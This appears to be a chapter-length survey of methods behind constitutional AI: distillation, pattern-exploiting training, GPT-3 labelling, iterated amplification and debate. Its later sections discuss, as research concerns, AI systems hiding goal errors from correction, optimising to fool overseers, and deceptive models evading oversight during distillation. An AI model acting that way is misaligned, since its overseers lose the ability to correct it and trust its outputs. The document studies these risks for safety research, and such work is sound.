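H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target probabilities p. The weight w on the true labels works best when it is considerably smaller than the weight on the soft labels. Raising the temperature T shrinks the soft labels' influence on the student's parameters by a factor of about T². Multiplying the soft-label term by T² compensates for this and keeps the balance between the two terms roughly the same when the temperature changes.

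In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's training data. This made its built-in tendency to answer "3" far too low, but after they raised it, the network recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the soft labels on other digits, such as a 2 that looked a little like a 3.

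When there are only two options, as when the feedback model chooses between answers (A) and (B), the only information a soft label adds to a hard label is how close the decision was, because there is no third option whose probability could add more.

The teacher in distillation can be a larger network, but it can also be the same model with a long prompt, as in context distillation, or a person working with several copies of a model, as in iterated amplification. In the first stage of constitutional AI, the teacher is the whole process of answering, criticising and revising, and the student learns to produce the revised answer without the intermediate steps.

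### How a student can outdo its teacher

It seems odd that a student could be more accurate than the model that supplied its labels. Suppose that 25 examples are so similar that the student has to give them all the same label. The teacher labels each one separately and chooses the right one of two labels 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The best the student can do with 25 conflicting labels is to follow the majority, which is wrong only if 13 or more of them are wrong:

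Σ from k = 13 to 25 of C(25, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(25 − k) ≈ 0.0004

So the student is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, although a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

Now suppose that the teacher's mistakes have a common cause, so that it gets either all 25 examples right or all 25 wrong. Each label still has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but the majority is no more accurate than a single label, and the student copies the teacher's mistakes. Mixed cases fall in between. If the teacher is wrong about the entire group 10 per cent of the time and otherwise mislabels one example in nine at random, its accuracy is again 80 per cent, and the student's is about 90 per cent. More labels from the same teacher won't raise the student's accuracy further.

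Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, give a theorem that makes a similar point. It concerns the classifier that comes closest to reproducing the labels of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters:

student's error rate ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × GPT-3's error rate

The theorem assumes that the student gives the same answer to inputs that lie very close together, as the student in the illustration does. The number c measures how well examples connect to each other. Roughly, any small set of examples within a class must have a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set, so that correctly labelled neighbours outnumber scattered mistakes and can correct them. The bound guarantees an improvement only if c is greater than 3, and c can't exceed 1 divided by GPT-3's error rate on its worst class. If that error rate is 20 per cent, c is at most 5,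 and the theorem can guarantee at best that the student makes half as many errors as GPT-3. If GPT-3 mislabels a whole cluster of examples that has no neighbours outside the cluster, the assumption about c fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

This matters for constitutional AI because the feedback model and the assistant both descend from Anthropic's pretrained language models. Some of the feedback model's errors may be random, as when an odd phrase tips a close decision, and these should largely cancel out over 182,831 comparisons. But suppose both models have learned the false claim that some dangerous mixture is a harmless home remedy. The assistant recommends it, the feedback model approves, and more comparisons only reinforce the mistake. Human labels would help here even if people made just as many errors overall, as long as they made them on different questions.

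### Pattern-exploiting training

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) describes a method that closely resembles the comparison stage of constitutional AI, which Anthropic published almost three years later. The method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), teaches a classifier a task from very few labelled examples by also describing the task in words.

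"Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference" uses three restaurant reviews to show why a task needs a description in words. "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has one label, and "You can get better sushi for half the price" has another. These two examples aren't enough to label a third review, "Pizza was average. Not worth the price", because the labels might be about quality, food, or something else. Once you know that the task is to identify whether a review mentions prices, you can give the third review the same label as the second.

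PET uses a language model that has learned to fill gaps in text. To predict how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant, it works as follows:

1. The researchers write several patterns, each of which turns the review into a fill-the-gap question. One adds "All in all, it was ___." to the end, and another puts "Just ___!" at the beginning. They also choose a word for each label, from "terrible" for one star to "great" for five.
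2. For each pattern, they fine-tune separate copies of the language model on the few labelled reviews.
3. All the copies then read a large number of unlabelled reviews and score the five permitted words. The researchers average the scores for each review and convert them into probabilities at a temperature of 2, following Hinton and colleagues.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on these soft labels and becomes the final product.

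The table shows accuracy in per cent with 10 and with 1,000 labelled examples. The tasks are predicting star ratings (Yelp), sorting news stories by topic (AG's News), sorting questions by topic (Yahoo), and deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI).

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary training | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
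| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary training | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With ten labeled examples, ordinary training did no better than guessing. PET did far better on three of the four tasks, and most of the information it used about those tasks must have come from the pretrained model and the wording of the patterns. PET's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, except on MNLI.

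Schick and Schütze also built a self-training version. Each model learns from labels supplied by a random quarter of the other models, with a preference for confident labels. The training set grows fivefold in each generation. On news topics, this version reached 87.5 per cent accuracy without any labelled examples. When they skipped two generations and enlarged the set all at once, the results got worse, probably because the early models mislabelled too much of it.

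Small changes of wording made a large difference. After training on ten Yelp reviews, the worst pattern scored 39.6 per cent and the best 52.4, and with so few labelled examples there was no reliable way to tell in advance which was which. Averaging solved that problem, since PET scored 52.9 without anyone having to pick a pattern. But it barely beat the best pattern. If the copies had made independent mistakes, the average should have been much better than any one of them. They all started from the same pretrained model and read the same reviews, so many of their mistakes were presumably shared. (Some of the remaining error also lies in the task, because a review doesn't always reveal whether its writer gave three stars or four.)

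Side by side, PET and the comparison stage look like this:

| | Pattern-exploiting training | Constitutional AI's comparison stage |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A text and a question with a gap | A conversation, a principle and two answers |
| How it replies | Probabilities of a few permitted words | Probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" |
| Training of the judge for the task | A few labelled examples, used for fine-tuning | In the basic version, no harm labels, only worked examples in the prompt |
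| Several wordings | All patterns score every text, and the scores are averaged | One of 16 principles applies to each comparison |
| What learns from the soft labels | A classifier | A preference model |
| What happens next | The classifier goes into use | The preference model's score becomes a reward |

The two methods in the upper half of the table follow nearly the same procedure. People write a question, a language model's probabilities for a few permitted replies become a soft label, and a second model is trained to predict that label without seeing the question. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020), which adapts PET to text generation, notes that PET needs a fixed list of labels. A choice between two answers meets this requirement because it has only two possible labels, whatever the answers are about.

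PET's patterns serve a different purpose from the principles in constitutional AI, however. The patterns are several wordings of one question, and none of them defines what makes a restaurant good. The principles are standards for judging answers, and the standards vary; one favours the wiser and more ethical answer, another the less preachy one. Averaging over patterns reduces the effect of an unlucky phrase. Training one preference model on judgements under 16 principles also produces a compromise between values, without anyone writing down its terms.

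### GPT-3 as a paid annotator

The study by Wang and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, was mainly about money. GPT-3 was too large and slow for many practical uses, so they paid for its labels and trained smaller models on them. OpenAI charged by the token, a word or piece of a word, which made the price of a label

cost = tokens in the text × $0.00004 × (n + 1)

where n is the number of worked examples in the prompt. With two worked examples, a label for a short film review cost about a fifth of a cent. They estimated the price of a human label at 11 cents.

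"Want To Reduce Labeling Cost? GPT-3 Can Help" (2021) compared GPT-3's labels with human labels on nine tasks, including classification, summarisation and writing questions. For film reviews, $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels produced as good a classifier as $27.50 worth of human labels, a saving of 96 per cent. The saving was 93.8 per cent for writing headlines and between 50 and 75 per cent for the other tasks. These figures apply to small budgets, and human labels gave better results when there was enough money to label everything by hand. The human prices were also low, since they assumed one crowdworker per example, while the labels came from published datasets and may have been made more carefully. Small models trained on enough GPT-3 labels beat GPT-3 itself.

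Wang and colleagues also had GPT-3 label every example and people relabel those in which it had least confidence. On one classification task, this gave 80 per cent accuracy for $2.20, compared with 77 per cent for the same money when the examples for people to label were chosen at random. The method works because GPT-3's labels were much more often right when it was confident. It can't catch the errors GPT-3 makes with confidence, which are the ones a student model is most likely to copy. Anthropic later divided the work by criterion, with people comparing answers for helpfulness and a model comparing them for harmlessness.

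### A critic for GPT-3's output

The model in the Microsoft study labelled texts that people had written. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write the training examples and trained a second model to judge them. They wanted a large collection of everyday causes and effects, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". People had already written a similar collection of about 609,000 entries, at an estimated cost of $40,000.

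GPT-3 generated 165,000 events from examples in a collection written by people. A smaller version of GPT-3 then added seven kinds of information about each event, including what the person involved wanted, what they needed beforehand and what might have prevented the event. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million entries, which cost about $6,000 to produce. Crowdworkers accepted 78.5 per cent of a sample, compared with 86.8 per cent of the human-written entries.

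To raise the quality, the researchers collected human verdicts on 10,000 of GPT-3's entries and used most of them to train a critic, a classifier that predicts whether a person would accept an entry. They express the combination of GPT-3 and critic as a better teacher:

P(entry) ∝ P_GPT-3(entry | prompt) × A(entry)

A is 1 if the critic accepts the entry and 0 if it doesn't. In practice this means generating a large number of entries and throwing away the ones that fail. The critic recognised both clumsy wording and bad logic, as in "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". The stricter its threshold, the better the remaining collection:

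| Entries kept | Accepted by people (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no critic) | 78.5 |
| 5.1 million | 88.4 |
| 4.4 million | 91.5 |
| 2.5 million | 96.4 |

The strictest collection was still four times the size of the human one. The researchers had worried that the critic would keep only safe and similar entries, and were surprised when the share of entries with clearly distinct wording rose from 68 per cent before filtering to 80 per cent in the strictest collection. In the human collection, the share was over 90 per cent.

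West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, to complete events it hadn't seen. People accepted 73.3 per cent of GPT-3's own completions, 78.4 per cent of the smaller model's when it had trained on everything GPT-3 wrote, and 87.5 per cent when it had trained on the collection the critic filtered most strictly. For a model of the same size trained on the human-written collection, the figure was 81.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that training on so many entries may filter out some of GPT-3's mistakes and help the smaller model specialise in one kind of knowledge. The critic, whose standard came from people rather than GPT-3, added another 9 points.

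This was AI feedback, because one model judged particular outputs and its judgments changed what another model learned. The pipeline resembles the first stage of constitutional AI, but the critic could only accept or reject an entry. It couldn't explain that the shirt was the problem, and nothing rewrote the entry. Rejection works when a model can easily generate millions of entries and most of them are fine. It works less well for red-team prompts if nearly every answer complies with the request, because few good answers would be left after filtering.

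### No verdict on conduct and no reward

In all this work, models learned to imitate model-generated labels. PET's classifier was trained to match soft labels on a fixed set of texts, and its training ended there. The preference model in constitutional AI learns from soft labels in much the same way, but its score is then used as a reward to train another model, which can exploit any flaw in it. West and colleagues used a critic to reject some of GPT-3's entries, but GPT-3 could not learn to exploit the critic because its weights stayed fixed.

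The labels also concerned facts about a text, such as its topic, its star rating, or whether one sentence followed from another. Even the everyday causes and effects only had to be plausible. An entry in which someone steals a grandfather's sword and is then punished passes, because the critic checks only whether the effect fits the cause, not whether stealing is wrong. The norm classifier that Peng and colleagues used did judge conduct, but it could not be given a question in words, as a language model is in PET.

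Combining the two would have meant asking a language model questions about conduct and trusting its answers enough to train on them. Wang and colleagues advised against something very similar. Citing OpenAI's safety guidance, they warned that GPT-3 was not yet reliable enough to label "high-stakes" cases, such as identifying toxic language.

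## Iterated amplification

A distilled model can average out some of its teacher's mistakes, but the teacher has to be mostly right. Some tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or defending a large computer network, have no reliable teacher because they are too big for one person to do or even check. Iterated amplification is a proposal for building a teacher from copies of the student. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to give the same answers alone, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

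Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, developed iterated amplification in essays from 2014 onwards and tested a small version at OpenAI in 2018. By December 2021, he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

### Acting on a person's approval

*Approval directed agents*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital that copies Christiano's 2014 essay, describes an AI agent called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

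Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to giving an AI system a goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. He expected a badly designed approval-directed agent to fail less severely. If the human overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does sloppy work, and the overseer soon notices.

Hugh's ratings need to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and also thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh gives needless caution 0.995 instead of 0, waiting has a slightly higher expected rating than driving, about 0.995, so Arthur waits.

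The essay also sketches a version for a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, the program estimates the rating Hugh would give, from 0 to 1, if he had a few hours to decide how good the action was. The designers can get a better overseer just by describing one. The feedback model in constitutional AI does something similar when its principle is to pick what a wise and ethical person would say, since that person exists only as a description. But Arthur uses the ratings to choose its next action, while Anthropic used its model's preferences as training data.

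Arthur takes only actions that look good to both it and Hugh, so it won't play a brilliant chess move that Hugh wouldn't appreciate. Christiano suggested raising this limit gradually. Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh oversees a slightly more capable successor, which could then advise Hugh on overseeing the next one.

### HCH and ALBA

In January 2016 Christiano described an idealised form of this arrangement. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

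If everyone consults two copies and the chain stops after n levels, an answer draws on 2^n − 1 people. That is 7 people for three levels and more than a million for twenty. HCH has no last level, so nobody can build it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, describes versions with a fixed budget of n calls. In recursion, each person can hand subquestions to further people. In iteration, people work one after another and leave notes for their successors. With three people, iteration looks like this:

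answer = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The first person starts on the question x with an empty note, the next improves on the result, and the last gives the answer.

ALBA, which Christiano also proposed in 2016, turned the ideal into a training scheme. A person's judgements train an agent that is less capable than the person but much faster. The person then spends, say, an hour on each decision and consults the agent thousands of times. This slow team trains the next agent, and the cycle repeats.

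Christiano wanted such training to cost little more than ordinary training, because developers would otherwise choose something cheaper and less safe. In 2017 he gave an example of a price he'd be happy with:

extra cost = 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

The 10 per cent covers learning a reward and making the agent robust. The team uses 1,000 times as many resources per decision as the agent, but it judges only one decision in 10,000, so it adds another 10 per cent.

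He also considered merging the sequence of agents into a single agent that advises its own overseer while it trains. The agent's advice could distort the reward, which would then favour more of the same advice. The overseer could counter this by judging some decisions without help or by consulting an older version of the agent. Constitutional AI avoids this loop because its feedback model doesn't learn from the assistant it judges.

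### The algorithm of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned these ideas into a working algorithm for answering questions. It has four parts:

- H is the human expert, who can split a question into subquestions and combine the answers.
- X is the model in training.
- Amplify(H, X) is the team. H chooses the subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H gives the final answer.
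- H′ is a second model that imitates H, so that the real H doesn't have to take part in every example.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion, gets X's answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before giving a final answer A. The program stores the transcript.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
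3. The program draws many more questions, lets Amplify(H′, X) answer them, and records each question with its answer.
4. X trains on these pairs to produce A directly from Q.

X starts out answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the simplest questions. Once X has learned those answers, the team can answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from those too. H′ has to keep training throughout, because X's changing answers put H in new situations. The helper is an average of X's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable.

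Once trained, X answers in a single step without having to reproduce the decomposition, and it may solve the problem quite differently.

### One task by hand

One of the experimental tasks concerns permutations, rules that rearrange a set of numbers. The experiments used up to 64 numbers, but eight are enough to show the method:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
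| σ(x) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Applying σ to 1 gives 3, and applying it again gives 6, so σ²(1) = 6. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the result of k applications, for any k from 2 to 63. H can look up a single application but has to ask X about anything longer. The decomposition roughly halves k:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), the team needs σ⁶, and X must already have learned σ⁶ from σ³.

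| Question | What H does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ³(1) | Looks up σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 6, σ(6) = 2 | 2 |
| σ⁶(1) | Asks X for σ³(1) = 2, then σ³(2) = 4 | 4 |
| σ¹³(1) | Asks X for σ⁶(1) = 4, then σ⁶(4) = 8, and looks up σ(8) = 4 | 4 |

H can answer questions about σ³ without help from X, so X learns these answers early in training. The team can then use them to answer questions about σ⁶. Once X has learned those answers too, the team can answer questions about σ¹³. Each new level takes only two or three steps, because X has already learned the levels below it.

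Mistakes build up in the same way. If X is right about σ⁶ 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, two answers will both be right only 94 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the team was always slightly less accurate at one level than X was at the level below, and that X was less accurate than the team it imitated. They started with sets of eight and made the problems bigger only when X matched at least 85 per cent of the team's answers.

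### Five toy tasks

A short program served as H in all five tasks, so the experiments involved no human judgement. The table shows how the program split each kind of question and how often it was called during training.

| Task | Question | Decomposition | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications? | Two runs of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
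| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of its two inputs, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match 0??1??? | Put 0 and then 1 in the first gap, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
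| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on correct answers. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly, using about twice the computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while H supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task. H′ could learn from so few because splitting a question is much easier than answering it.

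These savings matter if each example takes a person's time, but they are a poor guide to how many examples a real task would need. The researchers expected far more, since H′ might have to be a high-quality language model to imitate a person. They also acknowledged that a scripted H can't show whether people can break down interesting real-world problems. The experiments were also easier than a real task because the training set already covered every subquestion that H would ask. Designers of a real system would have to work out which subquestions to train X on.

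X learned by imitation in these experiments, but the researchers suspected that in many important applications it would instead learn a reward from the team's judgements, which is close to recursive reward modeling.

### Expert iteration and the missing score

Iterated amplification closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to look ahead and find better ones. The network is then trained to predict the moves the search selects, which makes the next search stronger. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano pointed out that researchers could immediately test candidate solutions for safe amplification in this architecture.

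But in AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go determine who won. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. A good answer is defined only implicitly, by how H splits questions and combines the results.

If H forgot the extra step for odd k in the permutation task, X would learn σ² as the answer for σ³, σ⁴ for σ⁶ and σ⁸ for σ¹³. It would output 3 instead of 4 for σ¹³(1). Its answers would match the team's, and nothing in training would reveal the mistake. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, a comparable flaw in the search would show up in lost games.

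The five experiments couldn't test this weakness because H's decompositions were correct by design. The experiments do show that training can remain stable while the teacher keeps changing. For real questions, the standard would be only as good as the person's choices, much as in constitutional AI it is only as good as the principles and the model that interprets them.

### The argument for safety

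Christiano hoped that the method would produce systems far more capable than people that still try to do what people want. In brief, the argument is:

1. Hard questions split into easier ones, so a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy.
2. If the person and the copies are aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want, the whole team is aligned.
3. A model that trains to reproduce the team's answers keeps the team's ability and its alignment.
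4. The process starts with an aligned person.
5. So enough rounds of amplification and distillation produce a model that is aligned and far more capable than that person.

The conclusion needs the first three premises to hold in every round.

### Do hard questions split into easier ones?

Christiano and colleagues illustrate decomposition with a choice between two transit systems. A person could ask separate copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. The cost question can be split further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, and the researchers hoped X would learn these along with the technical skills.

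Splitting a question this way doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics that make human teams hard to manage.

Critics doubted that every kind of thinking can be divided up like this. In one example, the members of a team know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day is over. It's hard to see how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, which requires calculus, if none of them ever understands the problem. They might follow written instructions that amount to a more intelligent program, but then the program does the thinking. Christiano replied that this was a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be broken down, and that he hoped to settle it with experiments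 on simple, concrete tasks.

Ought studied that question under the name "factored cognition", using people in place of the model. It was looking for a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation would be enough to reach that quality. If people solved a few puzzles this way, that would be evidence that the guarantee holds for those puzzles, but it couldn't establish that it holds for science or economic policy.

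*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) ties the method's usefulness to the same condition. If some tasks require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a model that imitates the tree won't be able to do them either. Only the people who supply the training data need to be good at decomposition, and they can be trained for it.

### Does a team of aligned members stay aligned?

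A group can do things that none of its members understands. Honest people could each carry out one step of a long calculation without knowing what the result is for, and their honesty would not affect the result. A team might also search for the answer its members rate most highly and find one that merely fools them.

Christiano agreed that a system built from aligned agents isn't automatically aligned. But he argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever wins approval, so designers should start with agents that don't optimise in these ways and combine them so that the system gains ability without starting to do so. He conceded that if a team of aligned agents did set up a harmful search, the problem would return.

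Even rare errors can matter when one answer depends on many others. Suppose each answer draws on three subanswers, each of those on three more, and so on for ten levels, and each answer at the bottom has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. There are 59,049 answers at the bottom, so the chance that at least one is harmful is about 6 per cent. Christiano recognised that error probabilities might grow exponentially from round to round, and thought the algorithm might need changes to prevent this.

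Hubinger is cautiously hopeful about this step. With unlimited data and training, a model that imitates its own amplified version converges on HCH, which consists entirely of people. If designers choose those people well and control how they work, all the optimisation should come from them, though they could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* also raises a theoretical difficulty: a scheme like HCH would not work under any existing model of agents with limited computing power, so nobody can yet prove much about it.

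### Does distillation keep the alignment?

A comment on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. X only has to match the team's answers on the training questions, and a model can do that without sharing the team's aims. Suppose a person asks for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something harmful in the background. Perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would rule out such harm, but it may require more intelligence than the person has. Beating a great Go player, for example, is probably easier than imitating one so well that experts can't tell the difference.

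Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation. He planned to have a more capable overseer inspect the new model, with access to its internal workings, and to search for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. Both were open research problems, and he said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for his approach.

Hubinger examines a version in which the amplified model checks its successor for deception whenever the training target changes. This overseer is at least as capable as any target the new model has learned to imitate. But the new model might compress what it imitates so effectively that it becomes more capable than its target, and a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger overseer. Hubinger thinks it could be easier to check a simpler property, such as whether the model picks its answers by how closely they match a fixed standard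 or by the effects they will have. A model that ignores effects has no reason to deceive anyone, but verifying this property in a large neural network depends on tools for looking inside it.

### Approval without amplification

Work on the full scheme didn't get far beyond toy problems. OpenAI had planned to replace the scripted H with real people, and later work on summarising books did this using a version of the scheme that learns rewards. In 2019 researchers outlined projects to apply amplification to high-school mathematics and to neural networks that imitate computer programs, but they weren't working on these themselves.

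By 2026 at least one sceptic of amplification was trying to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without the amplification scheme. He regarded the scheme as a dead end because he doubted that it could produce very powerful AI. His example is a person who takes pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. This person wouldn't deceive their idol even if they could get away with it, because they judge the plan by what the idol would think of it now, not by how satisfied the idol would be later. An AI system that judged its plans by imagined approval might likewise not be motivated to manipulate its overseers.

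The sceptic doesn't claim to know how to build such a system. The system would evaluate far more plans than people could check, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute might be wrong. The overseer also couldn't assess a plan that relies on undiscovered science. Amplification was meant to solve both problems, so anyone who drops it needs another solution.

### Is critique and revision a form of amplification?

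The first stage of constitutional AI is similar in outline to Christiano's method. In both, several calls to a model produce a better answer than one call does, and fine-tuning then trains the model to give such answers in one call.

The lack of a person coordinating the calls does not rule out the comparison, since no person coordinated them in the 2018 experiments either, and Hubinger allows the model to take H's place some of the time. However, the 2018 program's next step depended partly on X's answers, whereas Anthropic's program prompts for a critique and a revision whatever the previous answer was. In the grocery-store example, it prompted for another revision even after a critique had found the response perfect.

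Critique and revision doesn't split a question into easier ones, but amplification doesn't always do that either. In the shortest-path task, H sometimes asks X the same question H is trying to answer, such as which point comes first on the path from x to y. H then compares X's suggestion with another candidate, often a random neighbour, and keeps the one that seems closer to the goal. Critique and revision is also very close to Ought's iteration, in which each worker improves on the previous worker's work.

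A more serious difference is that Constitutional AI did not repeat the distillation step. The same helpful assistant wrote all the revisions, and the fine-tuned model never produced critiques and revisions for another round of this training. If the permutation experiment had stopped once X could do what H could do alone, X would have learned σ² and σ³ but no higher powers.

The first stage of constitutional AI is best described as one round of amplification and distillation. It relied on the model's existing ability to recognise harm in answers it had just given. Iterated amplification would have required Anthropic to have the fine-tuned model criticise and revise new answers, train it on the results, and repeat the process with a better critic each round.

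## AI safety via debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They came up with the idea while trying to understand iterated amplification better. Amplification relies on a person to split a hard question in the right places. In debate, a second AI system looks for those places instead, and it is rewarded for finding the weak point in the first system's answer.

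"AI safety via debate" addresses tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. People can label a picture, and they can judge a simulated robot's backflip even if they couldn't steer the robot through one. But an answer to a harder question may have a flaw too subtle to notice. A system that points out flaws would help, but its criticism might also be wrong, and so might any reply. In a debate, the objections and replies continue until they reach a point that a person can judge.

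### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Training raises each agent's chance of winning.

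Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which trains by debating itself. After training, the model can give its answer as in step 2, without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob then points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

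The debate follows a single line of argument, and the agents choose the points on which they think they can win, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The agents also can't change their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won at once, because Bali was already good enough to beat Alaska. The best strategy is therefore to open with an answer that will survive every objection.

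### What a limited judge can check

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a debate might add to a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The table shows which questions H can settle as it gets more help.

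| What H does | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question q alone | H(q) is true | P |
| Checks an answer x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Checks x after hearing one rebuttal y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | Alice has a winning move against every reply, at every turn | PSPACE |

NP contains puzzles such as large sudokus, where a finished grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Allowing one rebuttal adds questions about what is best. If one debater proposes Alaska as a destination, a judge who looks only at Alaska can't tell whether there is a better choice. But if the judge can compare any two destinations, the opposing debater, Bob, will name a better one if it exists. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long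 it takes, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Another example is counting the primes up to some limit. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice must split that half too.

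| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to do a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough.

The proof assumes that both agents play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy, to show that the judge's limits need not restrict what the agents can learn. Real agents have limited computing power, and most later objections start from that fact.

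### The experiment with handwritten digits

The only experiment in the 2018 paper involved no language and used MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from only four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. The judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time with four pixels and 59.4 per cent with six.

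The judge was then held fixed while two players chose the pixels. Both players saw the whole picture. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. Neither could lie about a pixel's value, but the player arguing for the wrong digit could pick misleading pixels. The judge gave every digit a score, and the player whose digit scored higher won. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each move by trying out 10,000 possible continuations.

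| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 85.2 | 59.7 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 |

The figures are percentages of pictures for which the correct digit won. In the middle column, the liar had to name a digit before the first move. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the picture as a loss for the honest player if any lie succeeded. In the last column, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

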